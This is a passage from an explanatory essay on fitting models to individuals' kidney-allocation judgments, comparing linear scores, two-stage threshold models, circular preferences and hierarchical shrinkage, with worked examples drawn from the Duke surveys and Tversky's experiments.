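For example, Cousins and colleagues fitted several models to one participant in the smaller Duke survey, where the patients differed in dependents, years of life gained, drinks per day and past crimes. The linear model showed that dependents and drinking mattered most and that crimes hardly mattered. The top three layers of the decision tree also put dependents and drinking first. Unlike the linear model, they showed that years of life counted only for patients without dependents, and that the first dependent counted for much more than the second. However, the tree did not show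 that crimes were unimportant. The researchers' own two-stage model showed all of these patterns.

If this participant had seen only the linear weights, they might well have approved them, because a list of weights doesn't show that a threshold is missing. Asking people to check a model works best for mistakes that the model's form can show. The results also don't establish which account was true, because the researchers compared the models with the participant's choices and did not ask the participant about the models. The researchers say their method's readability still needs testing with users.

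### Curved fits and straight ones

Evidence from other moral choices suggests that linear models fit badly. In *A subjective utilitarian theory of moral judgment* (2016), Dale Cohen and Minwoo Ahn fitted linear and non-linear models to people's answers to moral dilemmas. According to Keswani and colleagues, exponential functions often fitted best.

Cohen and Quinlan describe the theory behind that work in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*. Participants rate how much a person, animal or object is worth to them, compared with a chimpanzee set at 1,000. Many people's ratings of one item form a distribution. To model a choice between saving two groups, a program repeatedly draws a value from each group's distribution and takes a step toward the group with the higher value. The group whose boundary it reaches first is the one saved. When the distributions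 overlap heavily, the program takes longer to reach a boundary and the result is uncertain. Across several experiments, the model accounted for about 90% of the variation in choices and response times, and the overlap predicted both far better than the number of lives at stake did.

This is a good reason to distrust a model that counts every life equally. It is weaker evidence about the shape of any one person's rule, because the theory assumes that people value things alike and uses the pooled ratings for everyone. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* has the same limitation. Its curved formula for weighing civilian against military lives fitted the answers of a "representative agent", meaning the average over all participants. Averaging can produce a curve that no individual has. If some people start counting waiting time at five years,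 others at seven and others at nine, the average importance of waiting rises gradually, even though for each person it jumps at a single point.

A curve also fails when its inputs are the wrong quantities. In *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, Engelmann and Waldmann asked 432 people to judge actions that helped some people, animals or plants but killed ten others as a side effect. In one story, a prime minister diverts a river to help one tribe, and ten members of another tribe die of thirst. Participants found such actions much more justified when those helped would otherwise have died than when they were already well and became better off. This was the largest effect in the experiment. Cohen and Ahn's model does not predict it, because the model assigns value to people and things only in their intact state.

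The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued the opposite in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), saying that linear models often predict very well even when they are wrong about the process. In one experiment he reviews, researchers gave ellipses a value by multiplying each pair of three features (size, eccentricity and greyness) and adding the products, so the formula contained only interactions. Yet adding the three features with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, where 1 is perfect. People who estimated the values and received feedback after every attempt averaged 0.84.

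Dawes explains this by noting that if increasing each feature always moves the judgment in the same direction, whatever the other features are, a sum puts most cases in roughly the right order. The exact weights matter little as long as their signs are right, which he calls a flat maximum. Fitted weights begin to beat equal ones on new cases only with 15 or 20 observations per feature. This is a serious reason to start with a linear score when modelling a person from few answers, and the 92% in the dependents example shows why such a score often works.

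Dawes's comparisons mostly concern outcomes that someone can look up later, such as students' grades and psychiatric diagnoses. Linear models of expert judges usually predicted these outcomes better than the judges did, and a common explanation is that the model keeps the judge's policy and drops the inconsistency. In kidney allocation, no later outcome shows which patient deserved the transplant. The target is the person's own judgment, so the inconsistency the model drops may be part of what it was meant to capture. For example, a linear score would treat P17's changing weight on waiting time as noise.

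The flat maximum also makes the weights hard to interpret. If very different weights lead to nearly the same choices, the choices are weak evidence of which weights the person has.

### Same answers, different steps

Even a model that fits a person's choices perfectly may not show how the person makes them. Suppose one person ranks three features by importance and picks the patient who is ahead on the first feature where the two patients differ, ignoring the rest. Another person gives 4 points to the patient who is ahead on the top feature, 2 points for the middle one and 1 for the last, then picks the patient with the higher total. Because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1, both people always pick the same patient, so no number of pairwise comparisons can show which method a person uses.

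Cousins and colleagues prove that any rule for choosing between two patients from a list can be described as scoring both patients and comparing the scores, provided that the order of presentation makes no difference. Each patient gets a different power of two as a score, such as 2 for X, 4 for Y and 8 for Z. The differences between these scores are 2, 4 and 6, and each identifies a single pair, so a lookup table can map each difference to the person's choice. This works even for the circular preferences above, because the person need not choose the patient with the higher score. Saying that someone "scores both patients and compares the scores" therefore rules out no choices until the researcher restricts how the scores and the comparison may work.

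Answers can still rule out some processes, and in the dependents example two answers ruled out every linear score. But researchers need other evidence, such as what people say while deciding or how long they take, to tell apart rules that give identical answers. For example, someone who stops at the first difference should answer fastest when the patients differ on the top feature, but there is no obvious reason to expect this of someone who always adds up all three features.

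## Can a model follow the steps a person actually takes?

We cannot always infer the steps behind a person's choices from the choices alone, but a designer can decide which steps a model may use. If the hypothesis class contains only processes that psychologists have seen people follow, the best-fitting model is at least a plausible description of how someone decides. Cousins and colleagues published such a class in September 2025 and tested it on the Duke kidney surveys. They took several of its components from the kidney interviews, such as the habit of asking only whether a patient has any dependents.

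### Editing the features first

The model has two stages. In the first, the person edits each feature separately. They may ignore it, apply a threshold (waiting time counts only above six years) or rescale it (the step from 5 to 10 years of life counts for more than the step from 20 to 25). In the second stage, the person combines the edited features of both patients into a choice. The editing stage is an old idea in psychology. Cousins and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that editing lets people base their decisions on only the most essential information.

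The general definition leaves the second stage open. It could be a count of the features favouring each patient, a single prominent feature, or the Bradley–Terry formula. The version that the researchers fit to data adds up the edited features:

P(A over B) = σ(S(A) − S(B)), where S(A) = h₁(a₁) + h₂(a₂) + …

Here a₁ is patient A's value on the first feature, h₁ is the editing function for that feature, and σ (sigma) is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in score into a probability. With the usual choice of σ, this is a Bradley–Terry model with a curve for each feature. So far, then, the model class is the familiar additive model with a psychological interpretation.

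An additive model cannot capture context, where one feature may change how the person edits the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context is the number of dependents and that having one dependent adds 2.0 to a patient's score. Gaining 30 years of life instead of 10 adds 0.8 for a patient without dependents and nothing for a patient who has them. Patient A has one dependent and would gain 10 years, while B has none and would gain 30. The scores are 2.0 and 0.8, which gives A a 77% chance of being chosen. If B also had one dependent, both patients would score 2.0 and the chance would be 50%, because B's extra 20 years would no longer count. An additive model has to add the same amount for those extra years in both comparisons.

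Context makes the model harder to learn because it adds parameters. The smaller Duke survey described patients by four features with three possible values each. For that survey, a linear score needs 4 weights and an additive model needs 8 heights, but a model with one context feature needs up to 20. Cousins and colleagues therefore allowed only one context feature per person. They also added a penalty that keeps the curves for different contexts similar unless the answers provide enough evidence that they differ.

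### Five axioms

The researchers' second argument for the class starts from axioms about the choices themselves. In the table, H(A, B) is the probability that a person picks A over B. Aᵢ is patient A with feature i changed, and Aᵢⱼ is patient A with both i and j changed.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complementarity | The order in which the patients appear makes no difference. | H(A, B) = 1 − H(B, A) |
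| 2. Weak transitivity | A against B and B against C together determine A against C. | H(A, C) = f(H(A, B), H(B, C)), with the same continuous f for all patients |
| 3. Codomain span | Every patient has some possible rival for each degree of preference. | For every A and every p between 0 and 1, some B has H(A, B) = p |
| 4. Noninteractive compositionality | The effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both. | H(A, Aᵢⱼ) = g(H(A, Aᵢ), H(A, Aⱼ)) |
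| 5. Conditionally interactive compositionality | Axiom 4 holds whenever both changed features lie outside the context. | The same equation, for i and j outside the context set ω |

Cousins and colleagues regard complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span as properties that many people would want their decisions to have. They do not expect either form of compositionality to hold for everyone, or even for one person all the time. They use compositionality to define a class of simple rules.

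Their factoring theorem has four parts. The first assumes only complementarity and a list of patients, which may be endless, and concludes that

H(A, B) = h_out(h_inn(A) − h_inn(B))

for some inner function h_inn and outer function h_out. This looks like a two-stage process, but it excludes almost nothing, as the power-of-two construction at the end of the last section showed. Even a person who favoured patients with an odd number of years on the waiting list would fit, so the formula is no evidence that people decide in two stages.

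The second part adds weak transitivity and codomain span, which require the outer function to be a steadily rising S-shaped σ. Each patient therefore has one score, and the patient with the higher score is chosen more often. Preferences also have to grow stronger along a chain. If someone picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry version of σ implies that they pick A over C 78% of the time.

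The third part adds axiom 4, which splits the score into a separate curve for each feature:

S(A) = h₁(a₁) + h₂(a₂) + …

The fourth part replaces axiom 4 with axiom 5. Each curve may then depend on the patient's own context features, as in the example where years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The resulting model is a small decision tree over the context features, with an additive model at the end of each branch.

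Under the stronger assumptions that every curve is a straight line and σ has the Bradley–Terry form, the model is logistic regression, the linear score used in earlier sections. For choices among three or more patients, σ must have the Bradley–Terry form if adding a patient to the list never changes the ratio between the other patients' chances of being chosen.

Taken literally, the codomain span axiom requires every patient to have a rival for every probability between 0 and 1. The survey data can't satisfy this, because four features with three values each describe only 81 patients. Cousins and colleagues call the axiom a technical condition, and it is harmless if features are imagined to vary continuously. The proof also shows that the axioms don't allow a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the model can only approximate someone who would never choose patient A over patient B.

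The theorem establishes that a formula of a certain shape can reproduce any choices that satisfy the axioms. Evidence is needed to tell whether the formula also describes how someone thinks, and the researchers first looked for that evidence in simulated people.

### A simulated person whose rule is known

With real participants, nobody knows the true rule. Cousins and colleagues therefore programmed five simulated decision-makers, based on strategies from the interviews, and generated 1,000 answers from each. The first, DM1, compares two patients by points:

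- one point to the patient who would gain more years of life
- one point to each patient who has any dependents
- one point to each patient who has waited more than six years.

The program then adds random noise to the difference in points, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and DM1 chooses A if the result is above zero. Suppose A would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited 8 years, while B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 5. A leads by two points to one, so DM1 picks A 84% of the time. Giving A a third dependent wouldn't change that probability, but giving B one dependent would tie the scores and lower it to 50%.

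The fitted two-stage model recovered both thresholds: its curve for dependents rises between none and one, and its curve for waiting time rises beyond six years. Logistic regression cannot represent either threshold because it has one slope for each feature, and the researchers found neither easy to infer from the decision tree. The two-stage model predicted 76% of DM1's held-out answers, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for the tree. No model could score perfectly because DM1's answers are noisy.

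However, the model class can't represent one of DM1's three rules, which gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, whether the gap is one year or twenty. The model applies a curve h to each patient's years separately. To match the rule, h would need h(20) − h(10) = 1 and h(30) − h(20) = 1, but then h(30) − h(10) would be 2, while DM1 still gives only one point.

### A real person whose rule is not

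The paper's main real example, labelled P4 (not the P4 from the interviews), is the participant from the smaller survey whose models the previous section compared. The linear model did not capture this person's threshold for dependents or the interaction between dependents and years of life, and the tree did not show that crimes were unimportant. The two-stage method selected the number of dependents as the context. In some contexts, its curves for decades of life and for drinks also look like thresholds, which the other two models did not capture.

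The two-stage model correctly predicted 78% of this participant's held-out answers, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for the tree. Its two-point lead over logistic regression is smaller than the four- or five-point variation between repeated tests.

The curves give a more detailed account of this person than the weights do, but nobody can check that account the way the researchers checked DM1's. The model fitted up to 20 heights to a few hundred answers, so some of the smaller steps may be due to chance.

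### Accuracy on 55 people

Cousins and colleagues fitted separate models to 15 people from the smaller survey, with an average of about 383 answers each, and 40 from the larger one, with an average of about 330. They first removed the repeated scenarios, which avoids the possible overlap between fitting and test data in Sheraz and colleagues' study. For each person, they fitted the models to a random 70% of the answers, predicted the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times with new splits.

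| Model | Smaller survey | Larger survey | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, fitted to probabilities | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage, fitted to yes-or-no predictions | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.89 | 0.88 | not run |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
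| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice as evidence building up until it reaches a boundary. It also uses response times, which the simulated people did not have.

On real people, the two-stage model is barely more accurate than logistic regression. Its accuracy is the same in one survey and one percentage point higher in the other, and the researchers report comparable accuracy for every participant. The two-stage model beats decision trees by 7 and 11 points, which matters to a designer who wants a model people can read, but logistic regression is also readable and is simpler.

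There are several possible reasons for the tie. In the smaller survey each feature had only three values, so a curve could differ from a straight line only in the height of its middle point. Most pairs were random, and Dawes's argument about the flat maximum suggests that a linear score will get most random pairs right even when the person's rule is not linear. The models may also be close to the limit set by people's own inconsistency. These data can't show how close, because the researchers excluded the scenarios that people judged more than once.

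The simulated people show a larger gain, 0.89 against 0.85. This is good evidence that the method can find thresholds when they exist, but not that real people have them, because the researchers chose the rules the simulated people follow. They also switched off the context feature for these tests, which left an additive model whose curves could never change direction. The ordinary additive model scored 0.88, so about three of the four points gained come from using curves instead of straight lines.

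The same restriction on direction applies to the models of real participants. Cousins and colleagues justify it by saying that each feature in their data can be seen as pushing the choice one way. This is doubtful for body weight, because P15's point for normal weight requires a peak, which the fitted models could not contain.

The case for the two-stage model therefore rests on interpretability. The researchers argue that in kidney allocation no correct answer exists to check a model against, so the person must be able to inspect its reasoning. A readable curve would also let people correct themselves. Someone who saw that their model gave no weight to waiting time below six years, and thought this unfair, could replace that rule. These reasons are sensible, but no user study has tested whether people understand the curves, recognise their own reasoning in them or trust them more than a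 list of weights.

### Ignoring small differences

A class of models said to follow people's steps should be able to represent the steps people report. P18, for example, reported ignoring a small gap in waiting time and deciding by years of life.

The following test of the two-stage model against that habit does not come from the paper by Cousins and colleagues. The patients and the exact threshold are invented.

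| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 12 |
| Y | 3 | 11 |
| Z | 5 | 10 |

Suppose a person gives the kidney to whichever patient has waited longer if their waiting times differ by more than three years, and otherwise to the patient who would gain more life. This person chooses X over Y, because their waiting times differ by only two years and X would gain more life, and chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But Z has waited four years longer than X, so the person chooses Z over X.

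The two-stage model scores each patient separately and favours the one with the higher score. No model that works this way can reproduce a circle, where a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, so the two-stage model cannot predict all three choices, whatever the shape of its curves. Adding a context feature would not help, because each patient would still have a single score.

The rule also breaks weak transitivity. If all three patients had waited one year, X would still beat Y and Y would still beat Z, but X would now beat Z. The same first two results can therefore occur with opposite third results, so no function f can give both. The fitted model would also be overconfident about the third pair. If it gave X a 90% chance against Y and Y a 90% chance against Z, the Bradley–Terry formula would give X a 98.8% chance against Z, even though the person prefers Z in the original case.

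The problem would barely lower an accuracy score. Nine patients cover every combination of 1, 3 or 5 years waited and 10, 11 or 12 years of life gained, which makes 36 possible pairs. The rule settles 30 of them. In the other six, the patients would gain the same number of years and their waiting times differ by too little to count. A linear score that values each year of waiting at a third of a year of life agrees with the rule on 29 of the 30 pairs, all except Z against X.

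DM4, one of the paper's simulated people, has a habit that looks similar to P18's but doesn't cause the same trouble. DM4 takes the logarithm of each patient's years of life and rounds it down, which sorts patients into bands. With natural logarithms, 8 and 20 years fall in the same band, while 20 and 21 years fall in different ones. DM4 treats patients in the same band as equal, however much their years differ, and a curve on each patient's own years can represent this exactly. P18, by contrast, reasoned about the size of the gap between two patients.

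Counting the features that favour each patient can also lead to circles. Suppose three patients are equal except for the following:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| V | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| W | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The simulated person DM5 chooses the patient who is ahead on more features. U beats V on life and dependents, V beats W on life and waiting, and W beats U on dependents and waiting, so DM5 chooses U over V, V over W, and W over U. DM5 is the only simulated person on whom the two-stage model did not outperform logistic regression and the neural network. Cousins and colleagues give counting as an example of a possible second stage, but their fitted version adds up the sizes of the edited values, while a count uses only which patient is ahead.

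### Comparing first, then editing

The psychologist Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a model that can handle both habits. It reverses the order of the steps, comparing the two options on each feature first and then editing the difference. Applied to patients, it chooses A over B when

φ₁(u₁(a₁) − u₁(b₁)) + φ₂(u₂(a₂) − u₂(b₂)) + … > 0

Here u₁ gives the value of each patient's first feature, and φ₁ (phi) determines how much weight the gap between those values gets. For P18, the φ for waiting time could be almost flat for small gaps and rise steeply beyond three years. For someone who counts features, each φ would be close to a step from −1 to +1.

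Tversky thought that people often compare this way, because it is easier to judge a gap between two amounts in the same unit than to add up years and dependents. The kidney surveys show the two patients side by side with the same features listed for each, which probably encourages this kind of comparison. If every φ is a straight line, the formula gives the same choices as adding up a score for each patient, though the steps are different.

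But Tversky also proved that with three or more features, this kind of model is guaranteed to avoid circles only if φ is a straight line. If it discounts small gaps, it will sometimes produce a circle.

This is a serious drawback in kidney allocation. If X, Y and Z are all waiting for the same kidney, each loses to one of the others, and the rule does not determine who should receive it. Giving each patient a single score always produces a ranking, apart from ties. The same trade-off arises in training language models. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), most training methods give each response a single score and so cannot represent circular preferences; early models that take two responses together can represent them, but become slow when there are many responses to rank. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats it as an open question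 whether a fitted Bradley–Terry model recovers the true pattern of choices, since that pattern may not have the form the model assumes.

### Do people really choose in circles?

Tversky tried to produce such circular preferences on purpose. In the first experiment, people chose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. A shaded disc showed the chances, which made small differences hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore them and pick the bigger prize, but to pick the better chance of winning when the chances were far apart. In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard students showed signs of this pattern. Over the next five weeks, these eight judged every pair 20 times.

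Six of the eight students made circular choices, and for five of them the result was statistically significant. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80% and the fourth over the fifth 85%. But the same student chose the fifth over the first 85% of the time.

The second experiment was closer to kidney allocation, because it involved choosing between people. Students selected college applicants based on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky picked 15 of 36 students who seemed to ignore small differences in ability, then designed applicants around each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced circles. The best-fitting consistent preferences would have produced about 20%, and the threshold rule about 30%.

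These experiments show that options designed to produce circular preferences can do so in some people. They were not designed to measure how common such preferences are, and even the narrower finding is disputed. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamined Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals was lacking.

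A person whose ranking changes over time can look circular without ever holding a circular preference. Suppose someone ranks three patients XYZ on one day, YZX on the next and ZXY on the third. Each day's ranking is consistent, but over the three days they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X two-thirds of the time each. With five options, any single ranking can satisfy at most four of the five links in a circle, so changing rankings can produce an average of up to 80% across the links. The gambling student's average was 82%, close enough for chance to explain the difference. The two-stage model fits neither explanation, though. Given two-thirds for X over Y and for Y over Z, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 80% for X over Z, but the person with changing rankings prefers X to Z only 33% of the time.

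Other evidence fits the model better. Birnbaum (2010) reported four studies of the priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles that checks one attribute at a time and ignores small differences. Very few people showed the circles that this rule predicts. Most combined several attributes, and most showed interactions between the chance of winning and the prize. A sum with a context feature can represent both patterns. But gambles are very different from moral judgments, and the kidney interviews can't settle the question, because three pairs per person were too few to show whether someone like P18 would complete a circle.

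Cousins and colleagues' general answer to cases like these is that their axioms describe the idealised process a person would prefer to follow if nothing constrained them. They acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate transitivity, and ask whether ruling out such violations aligns a model with the process people use or with an idealised version of it.

This is a reasonable defence of the axioms, but it weakens the claim to follow people's actual steps. It also assumes that the circle is the mistake. Tversky noted that ignoring small differences is an appealing rule when measurements are unreliable, and someone could think the same about a small gap in waiting time. After the second experiment, one student who saw that their choices went in a circle told Tversky, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." When Tversky explained the rule that produces such circles, the student called it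 "a reasonable way to make choices". A model of that student's judgments could keep the rule or remove the circle, depending on whether it is meant to capture actual or idealised judgment.

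## How many answers are needed to model one person?

Curves, thresholds and context features let a model represent more of how a person decides, but each one adds numbers that the designer must estimate from that person's answers. A pairwise comparison provides very little information, only a choice of A or B.

Estimating even one number about a person takes many answers. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) described each participant in a kidney study by p, the probability that the participant prefers the patient with the greater life expectancy to the patient with more dependents. Suppose someone's true p is 0.7. After 20 questions that set life expectancy against dependents, the estimate has a 95% chance of falling between about 0.5 and 0.9. After 100 questions, the range is still 0.61 to 0.79.

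### Counting what a model has to learn

In the larger Duke survey, Boerstler and colleagues list 5 possible values for years of life gained, 4 for dependents, 4 for years waiting, 6 for working hours and 6 for body weight. A linear score needs 5 weights, one for each feature.

An additive model needs a height for each value of each feature. Raising every height on a curve by the same amount changes no prediction, so the designer can fix one height per curve at zero. That leaves 4 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 20 free values.

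If the number of dependents is the context, as in the two-stage model, each of the other four curves has a separate version for 0, 1, 2 and 3 dependents, which makes 4 × (4 + 3 + 5 + 5) = 68 heights. The curve for dependents adds 3, for a total of 71. The general definition by Cousins and colleagues even allows every feature to be part of the context, in which case every possible patient has their own score.

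The last column of the table shows why this matters. It gives the average number of comparisons, out of 20 random ones, that provide any evidence about one example value, that of a five-year wait (in the context model, a five-year wait for a patient with three dependents).

| Model | Free values | Relevant comparisons out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 5 | 15 |
| Additive, one curve per feature | 20 | 7.5 |
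| Additive, with dependents as context | 71 | 2.3 |
| Separate score for every possible patient | 2,879 | 0.01 |

A linear weight for waiting time learns from every pair in which the waiting times differ. The height for a five-year wait learns only from pairs in which exactly one patient has waited five years, and the context model also requires that patient to have three dependents. (The survey paper's total of 5.76 million possible pairs implies that one of the six-value features really had five values. The three larger counts would then be 19, 67 and 2,399.)

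Dawes's guideline of 15 to 20 observations per feature suggests 75 to 100 answers for the linear score. The same ratio is only a rough guide for the other models, but it gives 300 to 400 answers for the 20 heights and more than 1,000 for the 71. Neural networks seem to need even more. In *AllotNet*, a model of how people allocate humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) cites a guideline of at least 50 observations per network weight, which would mean 6,050 answers for a network with 121 weights.

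### What 20 answers can do

*Who Gets the Kidney?* reports fairly good results from modelling people with a short survey, although these guidelines seem to rule that out. It uses data from 132 people who each judged 40 random pairs of patients described by age, number of dependents and alcohol consumption. The researchers fitted a separate model to 20 of each person's answers and used it to predict the other 20. A decision tree with up to four layers was right 76.6% of the time, and a small neural network 82.4%. Language models that received the same 20 answers as examples did much worse. People in a second group could also choose to flip a coin, so the models had three possible responses to predict. Accuracy was lower for this group, at 71.1% for the tree and 76.1% for the network.

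The tree's lower score is unsurprising, because its four layers allow 16 end points, which leaves little more than one answer for each. The network's success is more surprising. If its inputs are the three features of each patient, its two middle layers of 32 and 16 units give it 769 weights, and it would need about 38,000 answers under the guideline. It probably succeeded with fewer because the researchers penalised large weights, which keeps a network close to a smooth, simple rule however many weights it has. The number of free values is therefore only a rough guide to how many answers a model needs.

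An earlier analysis of the same survey shows how badly a similar network can overfit. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) also fitted models to 20 answers per person and tested them on the other 20, but they measured the probability each model gave to the answer the person chose. For the median participant, the network gave an average of 97% to the answers it was fitted to and 61% to new ones. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published figures.) The standard linear model went from 59% to 58%, so it fitted the first 20 answers less closely but hardly overfitted. In the group that could flip a coin, the network dropped from 96% to 32%, slightly worse than giving each of the three responses an equal chance.

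A model can choose correctly most of the time and still do badly on this measure, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model is 99% sure of every prediction and gets 17 out of 20 right. Its accuracy is 85%, but its geometric average is about 50%, the same as a coin toss. A designer who wants to know when to trust a model and when to ask the person instead should look at both measures.

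The 82.4% also doesn't show that separate models were worth fitting, because *Who Gets the Kidney?* does not report how well one shared model would have done on the same test. McElfresh and colleagues compared separate and shared linear models. The separate models gave new answers an average of 58%. A shared model for 20 people also gave 58%, and one for 100 people gave 57%, though they tested that one partly on people whose answers they hadn't used to fit it. The comparison is imperfect, since the figure for separate models is a median across people and the others are averages. But it suggests that with 20 answers per person, fitting separate weights helped little. Across people, the fitted weights also mostly favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents.

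The 82.4% is about eight points below the 89% to 91% that Boerstler and colleagues reached with hundreds of answers per person, but the surveys differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the extra answers. They used different features, recruitment websites and models, and the mix of easy and hard pairs alone could produce such a gap. For example, a model that gets 98% of easy pairs and 75% of hard ones right will score 93% if a fifth of the pairs are hard and 86.5% if half are. To measure how much extra answers improve accuracy, researchers need to refit the same model to increasing numbers of the same person's answers.

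Twenty test answers are also too few to show whether one person's model is any good. If it predicts 16 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The averages over 132 people are much more precise, but someone about to rely on a model of their own judgments needs to know how accurate that model is.

### How many answers people will give

The obvious remedy is to ask more questions, but many participants in the Duke studies didn't finish. Both studies asked each person for 600 answers, in ten sessions of 60 over two weeks. Only 17 of the 30 people recruited for the smaller study (57%) answered all of them, and 35% did in the larger study. Boerstler and colleagues kept everyone who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 people in the smaller study and 52 in the larger, or 63% of recruits in each.

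In the larger study, participants spent an average of 8.5 seconds on each repeated comparison. At that pace, 600 answers would take about 85 minutes, so coming back ten times may have been a greater burden than answering the questions. The people who stayed may not be typical. If patient people also decide more carefully or more consistently, results from those who stayed will make other people seem easier to model than they are.

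It might be reasonable to ask a doctor who will use a model for years for hundreds of answers, but that is too many for most members of the public. One session of about 60 answers is not enough to model even a perfectly consistent person accurately, as simulations of participants with one fixed rule showed.

### Choosing features that people care about

A model needs fewer answers if its designer already knows which differences between the options are likely to matter. This knowledge is most important when the options are passages of text, which a computer converts into long lists of numbers. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) studied everyday moral dilemmas and converted the text of each possible action into 4,096 numbers. Each of their 450 participants made 20 choices, which is too few to estimate a separate weight for each number.

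One study had a language model write reasons for choosing either action in many dilemmas, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, privacy and adherence to tradition. For each dimension, the study found the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best tracked it, so each participant's model needed only ten weights.

To test the idea, they compared these models with models that gave ten weights to random combinations of the numbers instead. Among the 153 participants who only made choices, the meaningful dimensions predicted left-out choices better by 8.1 percentage points. They also did at least as well as the ten combinations along which the dilemmas varied most, which is a more informative comparison because random combinations are a weak baseline.

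Wojtowicz and colleagues also refitted the models to between 1 and 19 of each person's choices. As the number of choices increased, accuracy rose steadily with the meaningful dimensions but stayed nearly flat with the random ones, so more answers helped little without suitable features. Other participants could confirm or correct what the model had inferred from each choice. This feedback helped most when the model had few choices to learn from.

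### Borrowing from other people

A hierarchical model makes up for missing answers with other people's, because the group distribution gives it a reasonable first guess about anyone. For one weight, if the group distribution and the errors in people's own estimates both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

estimate = (n × own + k × group) / (n + k), where k = σ² / τ²

Here "own" is the weight that best fits the person's n answers, and "group" is the average weight in the population. σ² measures how noisy a single answer is as evidence about the weight, and τ² is the variance of the weight across people. The ratio k is the number of answers at which the person's own estimate and the group average count equally. If people are very alike, τ² is small and k is large, so it takes more answers for the person's own estimate to outweigh the group average. The formula is an approximation for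 A-or-B answers, and in practice a computer fits all the weights together.

Suppose the average weight on a dependent is 0.60 and varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.4, so τ² is 0.16. A σ² of 4 is about right for closely balanced pairs that differ by one dependent, provided the other weights are known. Then k is 4 / 0.16 = 25. Two people's own answers both point to a weight of 1.40, but one has answered 20 questions and the other 300:

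- After 20 answers: (20 × 1.40 + 25 × 0.60) / 45 = 0.96
- After 300 answers: (300 × 1.40 + 25 × 0.60) / 325 = 1.34

The first estimate moves more than halfway to the average, and the second hardly moves. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It makes sense because 20 answers leave a standard error of about 0.45, so a result of 1.40 could easily come from someone whose true weight is close to average. *A hierarchical Bayesian model for measuring individual-level and group-level numerical representations* (2017), which is about how people think about numbers, gives the same justification that moderating extreme individual estimates makes measurement more accurate.

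Shrinkage helps explain why Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model kept improving as they added respondents, while separately fitted models did not. Each respondent had 18 weights, for abstract features such as being old or being a doctor, but gave only eight answers from which to estimate them. With every new respondent, the hierarchical model had more data for estimating the average of each weight and how much it varies between people.

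The model also learns how the weights are correlated, and this can shift an estimate a good deal. Suppose the weights on child dependents and on elderly dependents have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. For the person with 20 answers, all about child dependents, the estimated weight on child dependents is 0.36 above average. The model would then estimate their weight on elderly dependents as 0.28 above average, although they have never answered a question about elderly dependents. If this person in fact cares only about children, the second estimate will be wrong at least until they answer questions about elderly dependents.

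### What borrowing costs

Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but not for everyone. In the example above, it reduces the typical error after 20 answers from 0.45 to 0.30. But it increases the typical error for the people with the most unusual views, those whose true weight is more than about 0.72 from the average. If weights follow a bell curve, that is about 7% of people.

The errors also lean towards the group average. If someone refuses on principle to count dependents, and their 20 answers point to a weight of exactly zero, the formula gives them a weight of 0.33. The model would therefore still favour patients with dependents on this person's behalf. After 300 answers, the estimate falls to 0.05. With few answers, a hierarchical model brings back some of the pooling that individual models are meant to avoid.

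A bell curve may also be the wrong way to describe the group. The people in the kidney interviews were split over whether dependents should count at all. Suppose 60% of people give a dependent a weight of 1.0 and 40% give a weight of zero. The bell-curve model pulls everyone's estimate toward the average of 0.60, a weight nobody holds. A designer could instead use a mixture model, which treats the population as several clusters and estimates the chance that a person belongs to each. If someone's 20 answers point to a weight of 0.2, the bell-curve model estimates 0.38, while the mixture model gives a 75% chance that their weight is zero. The second result is more useful because a few more questions could settle which cluster the person belongs to.

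Nowak's recent model mixes eight linear scores, each with its own weights on seven ethical criteria, in proportions that depend on the participant's context. Nowak trained it on 5.6 million simulated sessions with known hidden groups. It recovered the order of importance of the criteria perfectly but the groups only partly, scoring 0.671 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Nowak has not yet trained it on data from real participants. For the real study, which is much smaller, Nowak plans to compare it with a hierarchical model, the established choice for small samples.

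### When people use different kinds of rule

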